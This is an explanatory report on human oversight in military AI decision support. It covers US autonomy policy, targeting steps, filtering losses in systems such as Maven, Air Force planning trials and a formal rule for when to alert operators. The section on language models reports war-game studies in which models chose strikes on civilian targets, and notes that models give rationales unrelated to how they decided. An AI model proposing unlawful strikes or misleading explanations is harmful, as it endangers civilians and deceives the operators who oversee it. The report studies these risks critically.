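# Human-in-the-loop design for military AI decision support: when to alert operators and who is responsible

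## What is military decision support, and where do people come into it?

A military decision support system is software that gathers, filters or ranks information, or recommends an action, and leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces use such systems to combine data from drones, satellites, radars and intelligence reports into one picture, pick out vehicles or buildings that may matter, and propose what to do about them. The operator works with the system and receives its messages, and the commander has authority over any attack. In a small unit one person may do both jobs, while in a large headquarters several layers of staff may separate the operator from the commander.

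Military decision support systems in current use include the American Maven Smart System and Ukraine's Delta. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, describes Maven as software for intelligence and targeting, which the Pentagon adopted as a formal acquisition programme in March 2026. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. It now takes in feeds from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic detectors and electronic-warfare sensors, as well as reports that civilians send through a chatbot. Soldiers use it to tell friend from foe and to run AI analysis on live video. The Pentagon has over 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, the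 audit office of the US Congress, surveyed ten of them, and their tasks included identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive that sets American policy on autonomous weapons, is the usual reference for distinguishing them from decision support. It categorizes systems by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but its design lets the operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could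 be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

A weapon's category affects the approval it needs. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, notes that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. But three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, unless it fits an exception such as the supervised defence of a base against incoming missiles. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review.

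The directive's description of a semi-autonomous weapon covers almost everything that decision support software does. The software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to an operator, prioritize selected targets and time the shot, provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select. The classification therefore depends on one human act, selecting the target. Suppose software has found a vehicle, labelled it a rocket launcher and placed it at the top of a list, and an operator then presses a button to accept it. On the natural reading, the operator has selected the target, and the classification is the same regardless of how much of the identifying the operator did.

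The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not cover a stand-alone program that recommends targets to a headquarters. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in an online journal of law and security policy, finds that AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders do not fit clearly into the directive's categories. CSIS proposes extending the directive to any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Its proposed definition of an autonomous weapon still covers only agents that can select and engage without further human intervention, so a program that waits for a person's answer would presumably come under the directive's rules without counting as autonomous. The directive may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, though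 no new version appears to have been made public by early December.

### A strike, step by step

When a target turns up at short notice, such as a camouflaged rocket launcher at the edge of a village, American forces divide the attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

To find it, people first decide where to point the sensors and what kinds of object the software should look for. The software then scans drone and satellite imagery, because there is far more than analysts could watch, and marks shapes that resemble military vehicles. An analyst then looks at the marked shapes.

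Fixing the target means establishing where and what it is. Software can combine the image with other data, such as an intercepted radio signal, to produce a location and a probable identity. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report of June 2026, describes an unpublished US targeting doctrine under which AI would compare data from several platforms to check whether they confirm each other. The analyst has to judge whether the object is a launcher or a lorry carrying pipes.

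While the launcher is moving, tracking software follows it from frame to frame and sensor to sensor. A person decides whether to keep a drone overhead and checks that the vehicle leaving a barn is the one that went in.

Most of the deliberation happens in the fourth step, which has the same name as the whole process. Staff work out whether an attack would be lawful and worthwhile, which weapon to use, how many civilians it might harm and whether friendly forces are nearby. The commander then approves or refuses the attack. Software can help with nearly all of this. It can match weapons to the target, calculate the blast area, estimate how many people are in the surrounding houses, rank the available launchers and display a single recommendation.

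Engaging means carrying out the attack. Someone gives the order, and software may guide the munition. Some weapons let the operator divert the munition after launch. In the assessment, software compares images from before and after the strike, and analysts judge whether it destroyed the launcher or harmed civilians, and whether to attack again.

A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone takes a crew of three to six, according to CSIS, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage. Under the American doctrine, as NDTV describes it, AI is expected to shorten the time between detection and attack. That would also leave less time for human checks unless commanders set some aside.

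### What the software takes over

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a widely used way of describing this division of labour. It splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For choosing an action, the paper gives a scale of ten levels. At level one the computer offers no help. At level four it suggests one option, at level five it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level six it carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level ten the computer acts without involving the person.

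In the launcher example, finding and tracking are mostly gathering. Fixing the target and estimating blast and civilian presence are analysis. The commander's approval belongs to the third stage and the shot to the fourth. The assessment then starts the gathering and analysis again.

Decision support can automate nearly all of the first two stages and most of the third. If the screen shows one target with a weapon, an aim point and a time already filled in, the operator can only approve or reject it. The fourth stage still requires a person's approval, so the attack is formally a human act. But an operator who sees a single recommendation cannot pick the launcher that the software ranked lower, or take account of a family in the next house whom no sensor recorded. A screen with three options and the evidence for each would leave the operator a larger share of the third stage, though the decision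 would take longer.

### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about military AI usually describe the human role with a different set of terms. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop watches and can stop an action. When humans are out of the loop, the system acts without anyone approving or supervising each action.

The "loop" terms match the American categories only loosely. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) equates "semi-autonomous" with "human in the loop", while Just Security says the terms correspond only roughly and pairs "on the loop" with operator-supervised weapons. The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop". Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The American standard is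 instead "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a weapon can meet without a human in the loop (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The targeting doctrine of April 2026 uses the phrase in yet another sense. According to NDTV, a system under that doctrine has a human in the loop when a human initiates the action, unlike future systems in which AI initiates it and a human monitors. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That assurance is hard to assess without knowing which sense the official meant or which decisions count as critical.

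The same machine can also be labelled differently depending on the rules for using it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can fly the whole mission while a person supervises. Just Security reports that the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort, which puts the person in the loop.

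An operator "in the loop" can have less control than a supervisor "on the loop". The directive counts many fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous because an operator selects the target before launch, even though the operator may be unable to call the missile back. A supervisor on the loop with a working abort control may be able to prevent a mistake that the missile's operator could not.

The labels are an even poorer guide to what the person knows. Two operators might each be asked to approve a strike on the launcher. One has the video, the radio intercept and twenty minutes, and can send the drone round for another look, while the other has a map coordinate, the word "launcher", a confidence score and thirty seconds. Both are in the loop, but if the software has mistaken a lorry for a launcher, the first has some chance of finding out and the second has almost none. Even an operator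 with plenty of evidence may approve whatever the software suggests because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

### Alerts and approval requests

A ping is any signal from the system meant to draw the operator's attention, such as a sound, a flashing symbol or a box that covers the map. The map itself is not a ping, because the operator chooses when to look at it.

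Pings come in two kinds. The first, an alert, signals that something may need attention but doesn't ask for permission. Targeting experts cited by NDTV hope for a system that would automatically compare target files with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. If the public map showed a clinic where the file had a warehouse, the alert would prompt an analyst to recheck the file. The alert would not by itself stop a strike, so one already in preparation could go ahead if the analyst overlooked the alert.

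An approval request requires a person to authorise or refuse a proposed action, such as firing at the launcher. The answer directly affects what happens next and leaves a record of who gave it, so people naturally look to approval requests for human control and for someone to blame. An alert can matter just as much, because it may prompt the operator to doubt a recommendation in time.

American policy already requires something like an approval request in one situation. Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended must break off or obtain further input from the operator. The directive also requires interfaces to be easy for trained operators to understand and to show the state of the system. It does not specify how much doubt should trigger an alert or what evidence an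 approval request must contain.

### What the law asks of the people involved

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, places three duties on those who plan and carry out attacks. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian property. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage anticipated. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

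Software output feeds into all three duties. The label "launcher" helps people judge distinction, and the estimate of people in nearby houses helps them judge proportionality. The duty of precaution lasts as long as someone can still stop the attack, so it can require attention well after an approval. People remain responsible for meeting these duties. Under the directive, those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. NDTV reports that the April 2026 doctrine likewise holds commanders responsible for compliance, whatever automated tool they use.

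In a hypothetical case from Just Security, aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks. Twenty minutes later, with a commander's approval, a brigade launches a swarm of drones to strike it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The drones could search the area for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, but it is uncertain whether the original approval covers this, or whether the commander would be responsible if the swarm then attacked unlawfully. This case, like military decision support in general, raises the questions of when the system should alert a person and who is responsible for the result.

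## How does a system decide what its operators see?

A decision support system shows its operators a small part of the data it receives. The rocket launcher at the edge of the village can appear on a screen only if the data about it passes a series of filters, most of which run before any operator looks at anything.

### The filtering chain

Systems differ in their details, but the chain usually has six steps: collection, detection, matching, classification, ranking and display.

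Information is first lost during collection. Commanders and their staff choose where to send drones and which satellites to use, and administrators choose which databases the system can read. If no sensor covered the launcher's valley, there is no record of the launcher. A good map shows operators where coverage is missing, but not what was there. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a review of AI decision support for commanders, explains that coverage is also uneven. Units with poor communications may fail to report their positions, while a single busy sensor can flood the system with data about one area and lead both people and software to give that area too much weight.

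Detection software marks shapes that resemble the examples in its training data and drops nearly everything else. Developers determine most of what it marks when they choose that data, although a unit may be able to adjust the threshold, the score above which the system shows an item. If the software drops an object, operators can often still open the original image, but they have no reason to choose it over thousands of others. Detection also gets worse in unfamiliar conditions. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston, which might fail on images of Germany or Russia.

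The software next matches reports, because several sensors may have picked up the same launcher. It compares positions, times and other features, and merges reports that seem to describe one object. If the matching rule is too loose, two launchers parked side by side appear as one symbol. If it is too strict, one launcher appears as three symbols, each with too little evidence to pass the next step. Engineers usually write this rule, and operators can find a mistake only if the interface lets them open the reports behind a symbol.

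Classification gives each object a label and a score, such as "launcher, 0.82". That score means "right 82 times in 100" only if someone has checked such scores against the truth in similar conditions. The system hides objects that score below a set threshold. The label also discards information, so a vehicle that scores 0.51 as a lorry and 0.49 as a launcher may appear simply as a lorry. Developers choose the categories, but users sometimes write their own rules. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product of the American software company Palantir, which the company says can notify users when the data meet conditions they have defined. Users who wrote a rule can at least work out what it excludes.

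Ranking keeps every object on the list, but if there are sixty objects and the staff have time for ten, the other fifty go unreviewed. The order depends on the weights that developers and commanders assign to factors such as threat and distance. Operators can scroll down to see low-ranked objects unless the system cuts the list off.

The last filter is the display, which may show each user something different. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), states that Maven can restrict data and change the interface based on a user's role or security clearance. This allows American forces to share a map with allies, but two officers discussing the same target may see different evidence, and the one who sees less may not know that anything is missing.

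### How the losses compound

Suppose an area contains 1,000 objects that the operators would want to see, and three stages each keep 90 per cent of the relevant objects that reach them. The first stage passes on 900, the second 810 and the third 729:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

If three stages each keep 90 per cent of what they receive, about 73 per cent of the original input reaches the screen. With six stages, about 53 per cent does. To keep 90 per cent overall, each of three stages would have to keep about 96.5 per cent, and each of six about 98.3 per cent.

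This calculation assumes that each stage's 90 per cent is a share of what the previous stage passed on. If testers instead measured each stage separately on all 1,000 objects, the total would depend on how far the failures overlap. If every stage misses the same 100 well-camouflaged launchers, 900 objects get through, but if each stage misses a different 100, only 700 do.

In the original example, the operators see 729 symbols and nothing to indicate the other 271. False detections are easier to deal with than misses, because an analyst can look at a marked lorry and reject it. In Maven, human analysts review the software's labels, so they can remove false detections but cannot restore an object that the software never labelled. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the mistakes that result from misses as errors of omission, in which people fail to act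 because the automation gave no alert.

To estimate the loss, analysts have to check a random sample of the images the system discarded. If they find vehicles in five out of 500, then roughly 1 per cent of all discarded images contain vehicles, or about 10,000 in every million. Checking the sample uses up some of the analysts' time that the filter is meant to save.

Relevant objects also include those that weigh against an attack, such as schools and clinics. A detector trained only on military vehicles can't label a school, and a ranking by military value is unlikely to put a clinic near the top. If the chain drops a launcher, the attacker loses an opportunity, but a commander who isn't shown the clinic next door may approve a strike without knowing that there are patients inside.

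### Maven and the figure of twenty people

Maven is the best-documented system of this kind. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) reports that the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Maven shows the data on one map, where yellow boxes mark the potential targets that image-recognition models found. In the same program, a user can select a potential target, compare the aircraft or other weapons available to strike it, order the strike and watch the result.

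A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the weapons. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, it compares them on criteria that include time to strike, distance and fuel. These criteria are sensible, but a slower aircraft with a smaller bomb would rank low on all of them even if it would endanger fewer people in the surrounding houses. That option would move up only if the ranking also included expected civilian harm.

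CSET's report describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and progressed to live fire at practice targets. Operators had some control over the filters because they could choose which algorithms to apply, and they switched some off when they saw accuracy fall. When changing weather made one algorithm less reliable, soldiers worked with the developers to improve it. Both responses depend on people noticing the problem, and a box around the wrong object is easier to notice than a missing box.

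The report is also the source of the widely repeated claim that the corps, using roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, without attributing quotations to them. The team also watched one development exercise and consulted press reports and contract records. But the passage making this claim cites no document or data, and it does not explain whether "performance" means speed, accuracy or the number of targets. It also compares an exercise with a war, and the two head counts may not cover the same jobs.

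Later publications have given the figure more weight than this evidence can support. CSIS quotes it as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. Kahn and colleagues cite the report for a hundredfold reduction in targeting time, although the passage compares numbers of staff and gives no times. The figure is probably best read as an estimate from people close to the programme. Maven plausibly saved a great deal of labour, since it replaced work that staff had done by hand across eight or nine systems, but nobody has published the measurements.

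Army leaders hope Maven will let firing units make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people divided these equally and each decided alone, each would have 72 seconds per decision. At that pace, they would have to trust most of the system's filtering without checking it.

### The Air Force trials

Some systems also generate the options a commander chooses from. In 2025 the US Air Force tested such tools in Las Vegas in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Most of the published results come from the Air Force's own public affairs office.

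In the second experiment, seven teams of developers built software to choose the best available weapon for an identified target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human teams, with similar accuracy. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force said that one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

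An Air Force general gave a more cautious account of the same experiment. He said the software was about 400 times faster than human staff, but that people would still have to check whether its plans were viable (Breaking Defense, 2025). Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that the staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the software about eight seconds to produce ten. The software was therefore about 400 times faster per plan and about 120 times faster for the whole job, not counting the time needed to check the results.

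The third experiment involved American, British and Canadian operators. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to devise courses of action, of which 48 per cent were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action met the same standard. These figures compare the best of several tools with typical human performance, and Henley gives no scores for the other tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training does not usually cover scenarios of this kind, which may have lowered the human score. The simulation included weather only when organisers added it by hand. One participating officer described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting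 point.

Even a 97 per cent score does not show that the best plan was among the options. Generating more options also creates more filtering work. No commander will read 300 solutions to one problem, so staff or more software must select a few. If the validity rate were 70 per cent, about 90 of the 300 would be unusable. A commander who sees three good plans may not know what the other 297 were or why they were left out.

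### Language models as filters

Some systems also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) concludes that their ability to summarise and generate text makes them directly useful for many military purposes. According to CSIS, the models in Maven can work through documents that users upload, answer questions in ordinary language, look for patterns in thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. An unnamed official claimed that they increase targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

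A language model can filter by omission. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of forty reports about the village, one of which mentions that a clinic has moved into the warehouse beside the launcher. A five-line summary may leave this out. With an object detector, the analyst could lower the threshold to see what else appears, but a summary has no such setting. Linking each sentence to its source would help the analyst check the summary's claims but would not reveal omissions. The analyst's question also acts as a filter, since someone who asks only about enemy vehicles may get an accurate answer that doesn't mention the clinic.

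Wording can also shape the decision. Probasco and colleagues compare a system that displays "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with one that reports that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90% of the cases with the same indicators. The second version prompts the reader to ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble this one. Language models can also give plausible reasons that do not reflect how they arrived at a recommendation, and Probasco and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

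The actions a model proposes may themselves be a problem. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested this in 90 simulated crises, with each of three models running ten in each of three regions. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

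| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 14.77 |

Because the intervals are wide, only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 in the number of civilian strikes was statistically significant. Each simulation allowed 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets in only about 1.4 per cent of them. But a staff that receives hundreds of proposals would have to catch every proposed strike on a civilian target.

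Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three historical attacks. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. If that pattern holds elsewhere, testing a model one question at a time could miss it.

The simulations only loosely resemble decision support. The models played governments rather than advising a staff, the list of actions may have encouraged violence, and there was no human comparison group. The models are also old, but more recent tests have found problems in newer ones. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on 136 scenarios based on historical events. It found failures to comply with international humanitarian law, and performance collapsed when the researchers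 degraded 40 per cent of the information. The collapse matters for a model at the end of a filtering chain, which receives only what the earlier steps have left. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) put 519 questions based on military law and ethics to 21 commercial models and also found serious gaps. None of these tests measures what a model leaves out of a summary.

Drinkall concludes that when an armed force chooses a model, it also chooses a level of legal and moral risk. That choice may be made for non-military reasons. Anthropic's Claude has supplied Maven's language functions, but the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work after a dispute over contract terms, according to CSIS. Anthropic is challenging the decision in court. A replacement could summarise the same reports differently, and operators would have no simple way to tell how the summaries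 had changed.

### When does the decision begin?

The case for filtering is that nobody can review everything. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. The Pentagon collects far more than that. Before Maven, some drone footage went entirely unwatched, and the project's founding director recalled that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Leaving footage unwatched is also a form of filtering, and an arbitrary one, because what gets seen can depend on who is on shift. Staff have also always chosen what to show commanders. Software can at least apply the same rule every time, and people can test it.

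The opposing case is that a filter makes part of the decision before the commander does. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) argues that military decisions are the outputs of processes rather than single moments, and that adding software to the process changes how those decisions are made. Its main example is the "decision point", a moment in an operation when planners expect the commander to have to make a choice. Staff list the likely events and the planned responses in a table beforehand. If software then judges whether events match the table, it affects when the commander faces a choice and what that choice appears to be. The commander can still reject options, but only those the process has presented. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, calls this danger a "triage trap", in which the system determines which options a commander sees.

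The two arguments are compatible. Filtering is unavoidable, and it gives whoever sets the rules a share in the decision. The size of that share depends partly on design. Operators have more control if they can see how many items each filtering step removed, change the thresholds, and search the discarded material.

The rules also matter after a strike. When a US strike in Kabul killed civilians by mistake in 2021, reviewers reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, according to War on the Rocks. Reviewers of a strike that began with software would also need to know what the software had dropped, which thresholds were in force and which version of each model was running. A recording of the operator's screen would contain none of this, so the system has to log it at the time.

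## When is it worth interrupting the operator?

When an item has passed every filter, the system can leave it on the map for the operator to find among everything else on the screen, or send a ping. A ping takes the operator away from other work, so it is worth sending only if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the disruption.

### The ping rule

Let p be the chance that an item needs a person's judgment, meaning the outcome will be wrong if nobody steps in. Let r be the chance that the person, once alerted, corrects the outcome. H is the harm that a correction averts, and c is the loss caused by the interruption.

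Every ping costs c. It averts H only if the item needed judgment and the person put it right, which happens with probability p × r. The expected gain is therefore p × r × H − c, and the system should ping when

p × r × H > c, or equivalently p > c / (r × H)

With one minute of the operator's attention as the unit, c = 1. If the operator corrects half of the cases that need it (r = 0.5) and a correction is worth 200 minutes (H = 200), the threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 200), or 1 per cent. Alerts for items right at that threshold are still worth sending, even though 99 in every 100 will be unnecessary.

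If operators correct only one case in ten, perhaps because they get thirty seconds and a map coordinate, the threshold rises to 5 per cent. If instead a correction averts ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. If operators correct no cases, r is zero and no ping is worth sending, however great the danger. The designer then has to give operators better evidence or more time before adding any pings. Experiments on how often people catch a machine's mistakes, covered in a later section, are therefore also evidence about where to set thresholds.

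H is hard to set because there is no agreed way to value civilian lives in minutes of attention. But any alert threshold implies a value for H, which can be calculated from the rule. If r = 0.5 and c = 1, alerting only above 20 per cent implies that the harm at stake is worth ten minutes of an operator's time, which would be hard to defend if the harm is a strike on a clinic.

### What an interruption costs

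In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Microsoft researchers Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) worked out a fuller version of this comparison for office email. They proposed that a computer should notify its user when the expected value of the alert exceeds the expected cost of the interruption, and they broke both quantities down further.

How disruptive an alert is depends on what the user is doing and on the form of the alert. The software estimates the user's activity from the calendar, the sound in the room, and keyboard and mouse use, then averages the disruption over the possible states of attention. A box that covers the middle of the screen until the user dismisses it is more disruptive than one that appears and then fades. A box that covers the screen could be far more disruptive to an operator following a moving vehicle than during a quiet watch.

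The value of an alert is what it gains over sending none. People check their email anyway, so an alert prevents only the losses that would build up before they next looked. Suppose a report about the launcher loses 2 units of value a minute, and the operator checks the list every 30 minutes. A new report waits 15 minutes on average, so an immediate alert saves an average of 30 units. That justifies the interruption if it does 10 units of harm, but if it does 50, the system should hold the alert until the operator is free. Horvitz and colleagues also consider bundling several messages into one alert, so that the operator is interrupted only once. They warn that adding up the messages' separate values may overstate the total if they concern the same thing, as twenty reports of one convoy would.

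For simplicity, the main formulas assume that losses grow at a constant rate. This assumption fits poorly when a launcher is about to drive away, because a short delay may do no harm but a slightly longer one may let it escape.

Limited attention raises the effective cost of every ping, because time spent on one item is taken from another. Suppose 200 items a day clear the threshold but the operator has time for only 50. The system then has to raise the cost it assigns to each ping until only 50 items clear the threshold. If that cost rises from 1 to 4, every threshold goes up fourfold. With r = 0.5, an item with H = 200 now needs a 4 per cent chance of requiring judgment instead of 1 per cent, and an item with H = 20 needs 40 per cent instead of 10. For an item with H = 5, the threshold rises from 40 per cent to 160, so the system will never ping the operator about it.

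In a medical simulation, a limit on alarms would also have suppressed some warnings entirely. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* describes software that predicted which of nine symptoms would get worse. When each symptom had its own 10 per cent alarm rate, alarms preceded 35.7 per cent of treatments. To cut the combined rate to 10 per cent, the researchers tried a single risk threshold of 41 per cent for every symptom. Anxiety and nausea, which worsened least often, would then never have set off an alarm. The cap took no account of severity, whereas the ping rule would have kept a lower threshold for a rare symptom that did serious harm.

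Designers can also set the threshold according to how many alerts people can handle. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) does this for anomaly detectors, with operators who can consider one alert a minute on average from about 1.5 million scores. An adaptive version recalculated the threshold as the flow of data changed. The flow nearly doubled during simulated attacks, so the system became stricter when there was most to find. The paper treats the resulting drop in precision as an artefact of its simulation, but a headquarters could face the same problem, since a battle also produces more data.

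A fixed daily budget does not account for queues. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a language model that can answer a question itself or pass it to human experts who may already have a backlog. Each new case delays the ones behind it. If the experts clear one case per round, the total waiting cost for a queue of b cases is b(b + 1)/2 times the cost of holding one case for one round. That multiple is 15 for a queue of five and 55 for a queue of ten, so doubling the queue nearly quadruples the waiting cost. Under the best policy, the model sends a case to the experts only when the expected cost of an error exceeds the review cost plus the cost of the added delay. In a test on medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference while the experts kept up, but it became essential once cases accumulated.

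### Rare events and false alarms

Most of what a military system watches needs no human judgment, which limits how reliable its alerts can be. Suppose a system follows 10,000 objects, or tracks, a day, and 10 of them need a person's judgment. At a lenient setting, it detects 9 of the 10 and raises false alarms on 2 per cent of the rest, or about 200 tracks. At a stricter setting, it detects 7 and raises false alarms on 0.5 per cent, or about 50.

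| Setting | True alerts | False alarms | Misses | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (90% and 2%) | 9 | about 200 | 1 | about 4% |
| Strict (70% and 0.5%) | 7 | about 50 | 3 | about 12% |

The share of real alerts follows from Bayes' rule. With d for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate, which is the share of all tracks that need judgment, it is

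(d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The 2 per cent false-alarm rate applies to nearly a thousand times as many tracks as the 90 per cent detection rate, so false alarms far outnumber real alerts. For half of the alerts to be real at 90 per cent detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars. Because collisions are rare, even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which analyses systems that flag people as suspects, calls this the base-rate trap. Stricter matching flags fewer innocent people, but past a certain point it also loses true targets quickly.

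The ping rule can guide the choice between the two settings. Compared with the strict setting, the lenient one adds two true alerts and about 150 false alarms, so about 1.3 per cent of the *extra* alerts are real. That is just above the 1 per cent threshold and well below the lenient setting's average of 4 per cent. With the values used earlier, the lenient setting gains 9 × 0.5 × 200 − 209 = 691 units a day and the strict one gains 643. The strict setting does better if each interruption subtracts more than about 1.3 units, or if r under the lenient setting drops from 0.5 to below about 0.47. Such a drop might happen if frequent false alarms lead operators to take alerts less seriously, which a later section examines.

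In signal detection theory, a detector has a sensitivity and a threshold. The scores of items that need judgment form one bell curve, and the scores of all other items form a second that partly overlaps it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Moving the threshold only trades misses for false alarms. Reducing both requires a higher d′, which means better sensors, better software or more evidence. Both settings in the example would need a d′ of a little over 3, so they differ mostly in their thresholds.

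According to *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), the best threshold can be calculated from the base rate and how bad each outcome is. In the example, the odds that a track needs judgment are 1 to 999 before the system has scored it. The ping rule requires a 1 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 99. To trigger a ping, a score therefore has to be about ten times as likely for a track that needs judgment as for one that doesn't.

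Base rates also explain why test results can mislead buyers. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) considers a radar operator who wants 80 per cent of detections to be real. When the signal-to-noise ratio improves from 2 to 3, the operator can lower the threshold and detect 94 per cent of targets instead of 63, while the false-alarm rate rises from 15 to 23 per cent. These figures imply that a target is present about half the time. If a target were present in only one case in a thousand, about 0.4 per cent of the improved radar's detections would be real at the same setting.

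The operator and the software are both detectors, each with its own sensitivity and threshold. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies the theory to a person and an automated weapon module that both classify an object as something to engage or leave alone. An operator who can look at the original video may be able to separate cases that the software cannot, but one who sees only the software's label and score can add little, and r will probably be low.

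### Would the person do any better?

Rules for when software should decline to decide go back to C. K. Chow's work on the "reject option", published in 1957 and 1970. Under Chow's rule, a classifier answers only if the probability of its top label is high enough. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-label example in which the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining to answer. The software should answer if either label has a probability above 80 per cent and decline otherwise. It would accept "launcher, 0.82" and refer "launcher, 0.75" to the operator, provided that the scores match how often the labels are correct.

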